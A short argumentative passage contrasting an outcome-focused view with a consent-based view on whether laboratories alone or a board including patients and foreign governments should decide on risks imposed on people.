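A record of predictions cannot show whether people exposed to a risk are entitled to a say in it. Suppose the laboratories made slightly better decisions than a board that included patients and foreign governments. Someone who cares only about results would leave the decision to the laboratories, while someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people without giving them a say would choose the board and accept a few more mistakes.
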